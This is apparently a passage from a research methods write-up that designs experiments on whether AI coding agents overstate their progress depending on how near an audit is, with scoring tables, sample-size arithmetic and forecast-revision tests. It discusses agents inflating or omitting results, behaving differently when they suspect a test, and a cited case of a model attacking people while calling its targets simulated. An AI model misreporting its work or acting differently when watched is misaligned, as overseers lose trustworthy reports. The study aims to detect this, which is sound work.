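Crossing the three variations gives 16 combinations, but only 11 are distinct, because an immediate check has no date to hide and a check that never happens covers nothing.

All the notices should state the same penalty and the same number of remaining reports. Otherwise, the effect of a distant check could be mistaken for the effect of a long future relationship. The notices should also give the agent a reason to inflate its report, such as a supervisor who cancels projects that fall behind. Without one, finding no difference between the notices would mean little. The chance of a check must not depend on what the agent writes, since *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* shows that this dependence alone can reward silence.

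The agent should not be able to change the code between the notice and the report. Otherwise, a near check could shrink the gap by making the agent work harder. The agent should still be able to reread its logs, and the experimenter can count how often it does.

The saved history should contain the agent's own earlier reports, because an agent may not defend a record that someone else scripted. To test whether the agent defends its mistakes, the experimenter can prepare two versions of the history, one where the second report correctly gives 12 modules and one where it gives 16. Editing one number keeps everything else the same, though the agent may notice that the edited report doesn't fit its other messages. Using only unedited runs avoids this problem, but agents that overstated their progress early may differ in other ways from those that didn't.

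### Scoring the report

Suppose the agent claimed in its second report that 16 modules passed when the logs showed 12, and it knows that 19 pass now. Four possible third reports would score as follows.

| Third report | Signed report gap | Overclaim | Omission | Leaves the earlier report uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "19 modules pass. Last time it was 12, not 16." | 0 | No | No | No |
| "19 modules pass." | 0 | No | No | Yes |
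| "24 modules pass." | +5 | Yes | No | Yes |
| "Session three finished, login modules now pass." | None | No | Yes | Yes |

None of these measures is enough on its own. Suppose that under a distant check half the agents report 24 and half report 19, for an average gap of 2.5. Under a near check, the agents that reported 24 might switch to the vague fourth report. The average gap among reports that give a number would then fall to zero, although no agent had become more candid. Missing reports also drop out of this average, so they need a separate count.

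The gap between reported and actual progress also has to be signed, to distinguish overstatement from understatement. The older GPT models that Wang and colleagues tested mostly understated their progress. If such a model began to understate less, an unsigned measure would wrongly show a fall in overclaiming.

A program can compare a reported count with the logs, but spotting an omission usually takes a person or another model. The judge should not see the notice, or it may expect more honesty from agents that face a check. The experimenter should also test the judge separately on each kind of report, because if 10% of reports contain an omission, a judge that never finds one is still right 90% of the time. *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied* (2026), a study of how honestly models report their work, set a threshold for each of its judge's categories before looking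 at the results.

### What the agent had evidence of

Researchers can use the logs to separate many honest errors from misreports. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* compared claims with the records that existed before the agent wrote its report. It distinguished claims that the records contradict from claims that go further than the records support. It left 56 of the 395 disputed claims it collected unresolved because the records could not settle them. A claim did not count as unfaithful just because it was untested.

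In an earlier example, an agent had 19 correct modules, believed it had 21, and reported 24. If the last three modules had already failed a test, the logs would contradict the report only on those three.

A failed test in the logs counts as evidence only if the agent saw it. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* counted a planted defect as read only when every line needed to identify it had appeared in output the model received. A similar rule would work here if it also required that the software had not dropped the result from the model's memory before the report was due.

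The experimenter can also ask the agent directly what it knows. In the customer-service study, *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives*, the researchers first asked each model a neutral question about what the customer was owed, with no customer present and no business incentive. They scored a later denial as deceptive only if the model had answered that question correctly. If the agent's history is saved, the experimenter can put such a question to a separate copy of the agent, so that the answer can't influence the report.

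This question is worth asking after each notice as well as before. If agents facing an immediate check say privately that 19 modules pass, while those facing a distant one say 24, the notice has changed how carefully they looked or what they believed. If both groups say 19 privately but only those facing the distant check report 24, the notice has changed how honestly they report.

Comparing groups also removes much of the honest error without anyone having to judge individual reports. All the copies have the same history, so any mistaken belief formed before the notice is equally common in every group. If the average gap differs between groups by more than chance would explain, the notice must have caused the difference.

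### How many tasks it takes

The usual formula for comparing two rates, p₁ and p₂, gives the number of independent tasks needed in each group, or arm:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when testing for a difference in either direction, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Testing both directions matters because students in the tax experiments were more honest when they had to wait.

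If agents overclaim 30% of the time before an immediate check and 40% before a distant one, the experiment needs 7.84 × 0.45 / 0.01, or about 350 tasks per arm, to detect the difference. Telling 30% from 50% would take about 90 tasks per arm, and telling 30% from 35% about 1,370. Testing whether the effect of distance is ten percentage points larger when the auditor reads interim reports than when it looks only at the code would take about 700 tasks in each of four arms, because the experimenter has to compare two differences.

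Reports from the same task can be correlated, so each may add less information than a report from a new task. With m reports per task and a correlation of ρ between them, the experiment needs 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many reports as it would if they were independent. For five reports per task with a correlation of 0.5, that means three times as many, or about 1,050 reports from 210 tasks in each arm. The correlation can be high. Three of the models that Wang and colleagues tested got every working-stage report wrong in 44% to 67% of the runs that had at least two such reports. Their scripted test covered 50,400 checkpoints from only 12 scenarios, so they treated the scenario as the statistical unit.

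Likewise, 350 copies of one saved history would show only how the agent behaves at that point in that task. The experimenter needs several hundred different histories but can use each one in every arm, which makes the comparison more precise. Suppose a distant check turns an honest report into an overclaim in 15% of tasks and an overclaim into an honest report in 5%. About 155 histories, each run under both notices, would be enough to detect the ten-point difference.

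Small samples can be very misleading. *Trilemma* (2026) tested workplace agents that had to choose between honesty, confidentiality and finishing a task. In one condition, 10 agents running on the same small model disclosed the confidential reason, but in repeat tests only about 3 in 20 did on average.

### Forecasts that should not drift

These comparisons require knowing the agent's true progress at the time of the report. Some forecasts can be tested with only the full series of reports and perhaps the final result. Suppose each report gives the probability that the agent will finish all 120 modules by session 15. An agent that expects to raise this probability in its next report should raise it now, so honest revisions should average zero and nobody should be able to predict their direction from earlier reports.

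In *Forecasting Efficiency*, Nordhaus (1987) tested this idea on forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices. Each revision should have been uncorrelated with the one before, but the correlation was positive in 50 of 51 tests. A forecaster who raised a figure tended to raise it again, as if the first revision had been too small.

A second test compares the movement in beliefs to the fall in uncertainty. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) measures movement as the sum of squared changes in a probability p, and uncertainty as p(1 − p). It proves that for anyone who updates correctly, the expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. Someone who often changes their mind without becoming more certain is overreacting, and someone who becomes certain with hardly any movement is probably ignoring evidence along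 the way.

Here is a series from an agent that grows steadily more confident and then finishes late.

| Stage | Probability of finishing on time | Squared change | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report 1 | 60% | | 0.24 |
| Report 2 | 70% | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| Report 3 | 80% | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| Report 4 | 90% | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Result: late | 0% | 0.81 | 0 |

The movement adds up to 0.84, but uncertainty fell by only 0.24. This gap is weak evidence that the agent hid its problems until the end, because an honest agent that says 90% will be late one time in ten. If the agent had finished on time after the same four reports, the last change would have been 0.01 and the total movement 0.04, far less than 0.24. The three rises in a row are also weak evidence, because three revisions would all go in the same direction a quarter of the time if rises and falls were equally likely.

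Augenblick and Rabin's 2019 working paper gives a formula for testing whether a single series of probability estimates moved too much. If the series starts at 60%, its movement must exceed about 2.6 to rule out correct updating at the 5% level. No single series can show that beliefs moved too little, because a forecaster who updates correctly may become certain in many tiny steps.

With many tasks, the experimenter can test whether movement equals the fall in uncertainty on average. Augenblick and Rabin suggest using this test only if the total movement is at least 3, which would take about 13 tasks like this one. Detecting a modest bias would take many more tasks.

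Even a clear failure of these tests doesn't prove dishonesty. Augenblick and Rabin found 20% too much movement in the beliefs of more than three thousand people who forecast world events. Language models also fail when there is no audit. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) found that models which leaned towards an answer tended to lean further towards it as they reasoned, so their later beliefs were predictable from their earlier ones. By contrast, *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that models overreacted to new data when choosing chemistry and biology experiments.

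Akke and colleagues also had to correct for noise. If an agent's real belief stays at 60% but its stated figures vary between 55% and 65%, a lower figure will usually follow a high one, so the agent seems to overreact. *Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts* (1997) considers another complication, which is that forecasters can face unequal penalties for high and low forecasts, as analysts seem to.

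Passing the tests doesn't prove honesty either. An agent could invent a series of events and revise its probabilities just as an honest observer of those events would. Only the final results over many tasks could reveal the deception.

These tests are therefore most useful for comparing groups of tasks. The experimenter can assign check dates at random and let the tasks run to the end, so that the seventh report comes just before a check in some tasks and long before one in others. Ordinary faults in a model's reasoning should appear in both groups. If forecasts fall predictably only when a check is near, the agent is probably doing something like the analysts' walk-down. The agent should report a probability, not just an expected finishing date, because the movement test requires a measure of the agent's uncertainty. Counts of finished modules are unsuitable, since everyone expects them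 to rise.

### What each explanation predicts

The experiment can also help to show why distance matters, because the explanations predict different patterns.

| Explanation | Immediate check compared with one nine reports away | If the check covers only the finished code | Most distinctive sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple deterrence | Fewer overclaims before the immediate check | Distance makes no difference | Overclaims also fall when the penalty rises |
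| Defence of earlier reports | Little difference | Still repeats an earlier error | Repeats earlier figures that were too low as well as too high |
| Spending of trust | Little difference if the stakes and the number of remaining reports are equal | More overclaims, because lying costs no trust | Overclaims when a report matters much more than later ones |
| Reward at the end of training | No difference if the agent expects a grader to read this report in both cases | Overclaims at every distance | Overclaims when it thinks no grader will read the report |
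| Carelessness | No difference, or fewer errors of every kind before the immediate check | Much the same | Gives the same wrong answer in private |

If deterrence keeps the agent honest, overclaims should rise gradually as the check moves from immediate to nine reports later. If the agent has learned to satisfy graders, its reports should be similar at all three distances, with more overclaims when no check will ever come. The experiment needs more than two distances to distinguish these patterns.

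Some signs require extra experimental arms. To test whether the agent is defending its earlier reports, the experimenter can use a history in which it first reported too few modules. To test whether the agent is using up trust it has earned, the experimenter can use the notice to make the current decision more important while leaving the check where it is.

An immediate check may affect honesty in several ways that cancel out. It may deter overclaims but also increase the penalty for admitting problems, so the rate of overclaims might not change with distance. Removing that penalty in some runs would show whether the effects had cancelled out.

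### When the model recognises the test

The greatest threat to the experiment is that a notice about a check may also suggest to the model that researchers are testing it. *Training Natural Schemers* (2026) recorded how often a model raised this possibility in its reasoning. In a sales task, it did so in 25% of runs with monitoring and 10% of runs without. In a programming task, the rates were 16% with monitoring and 17% without, so the problem depends on the setting.

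Suppose agents overclaim in 10% of runs when they suspect a test and in 40% when they don't, whatever the distance to the check. With the suspicion rates from the sales task, they would overclaim in 32.5% of monitored runs and 37% of unmonitored ones. Suspicion alone would produce this 4.5-point gap, which is almost half of the ten-point difference the experiment is designed to detect.

Merely mentioning a grader can change a model's behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) added different sentences to harmful requests and measured how often open models complied. Telling the models that a grader would assess the response, or that the situation was real, lowered compliance by about five percentage points on average and by as much as 44 for a single model. In an experiment on distance, all the notices, including the one that says there will be no check, should therefore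 mention auditing and be about equally long. Small changes in wording may also matter, so each notice should have several versions.

Researchers can also deliberately raise agents' suspicion that they are being tested. *Value Leakage* (2026), which studied how models' values bias their answers, told some models that the prompt was part of an evaluation. Those models mentioned testing more often and gave much less biased answers. The distance experiment could include such a statement in half the runs of every arm. If distance still affected honesty when all the agents knew they were being tested, differences in suspicion would be an unlikely explanation. If the effect vanished, the result would be harder to interpret, because the statement might have made every agent honest.

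A model may also suspect a test without mentioning it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic examined the internal workings of its model Claude Mythos 5.2 and linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts. But the company gave little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research in which models that said they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise would.

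Discarding runs in which the agent voices suspicion would undo the random assignment. If an immediate check causes more suspicion, the experimenter would discard more runs from that arm, and the remaining agents would no longer be comparable across arms. Stated suspicion can also be a poor excuse for bad behaviour. The UK's AI Security Institute investigated an incident in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted to attack real people during a security test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often gave invalid reasons for believing its targets were simulated. It recommends treating such behaviour as important evidence even when the model says that the setting isn't real.

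The opposite problem is that the agent may not believe the notice. Including a history of earlier checks that took place as announced would make it more credible. The experimenter can also ask separate copies of the agent when the next check will come and what it will cover. If they can't answer correctly, or say they doubt the check will happen, finding no effect of distance would show only that the notice failed.
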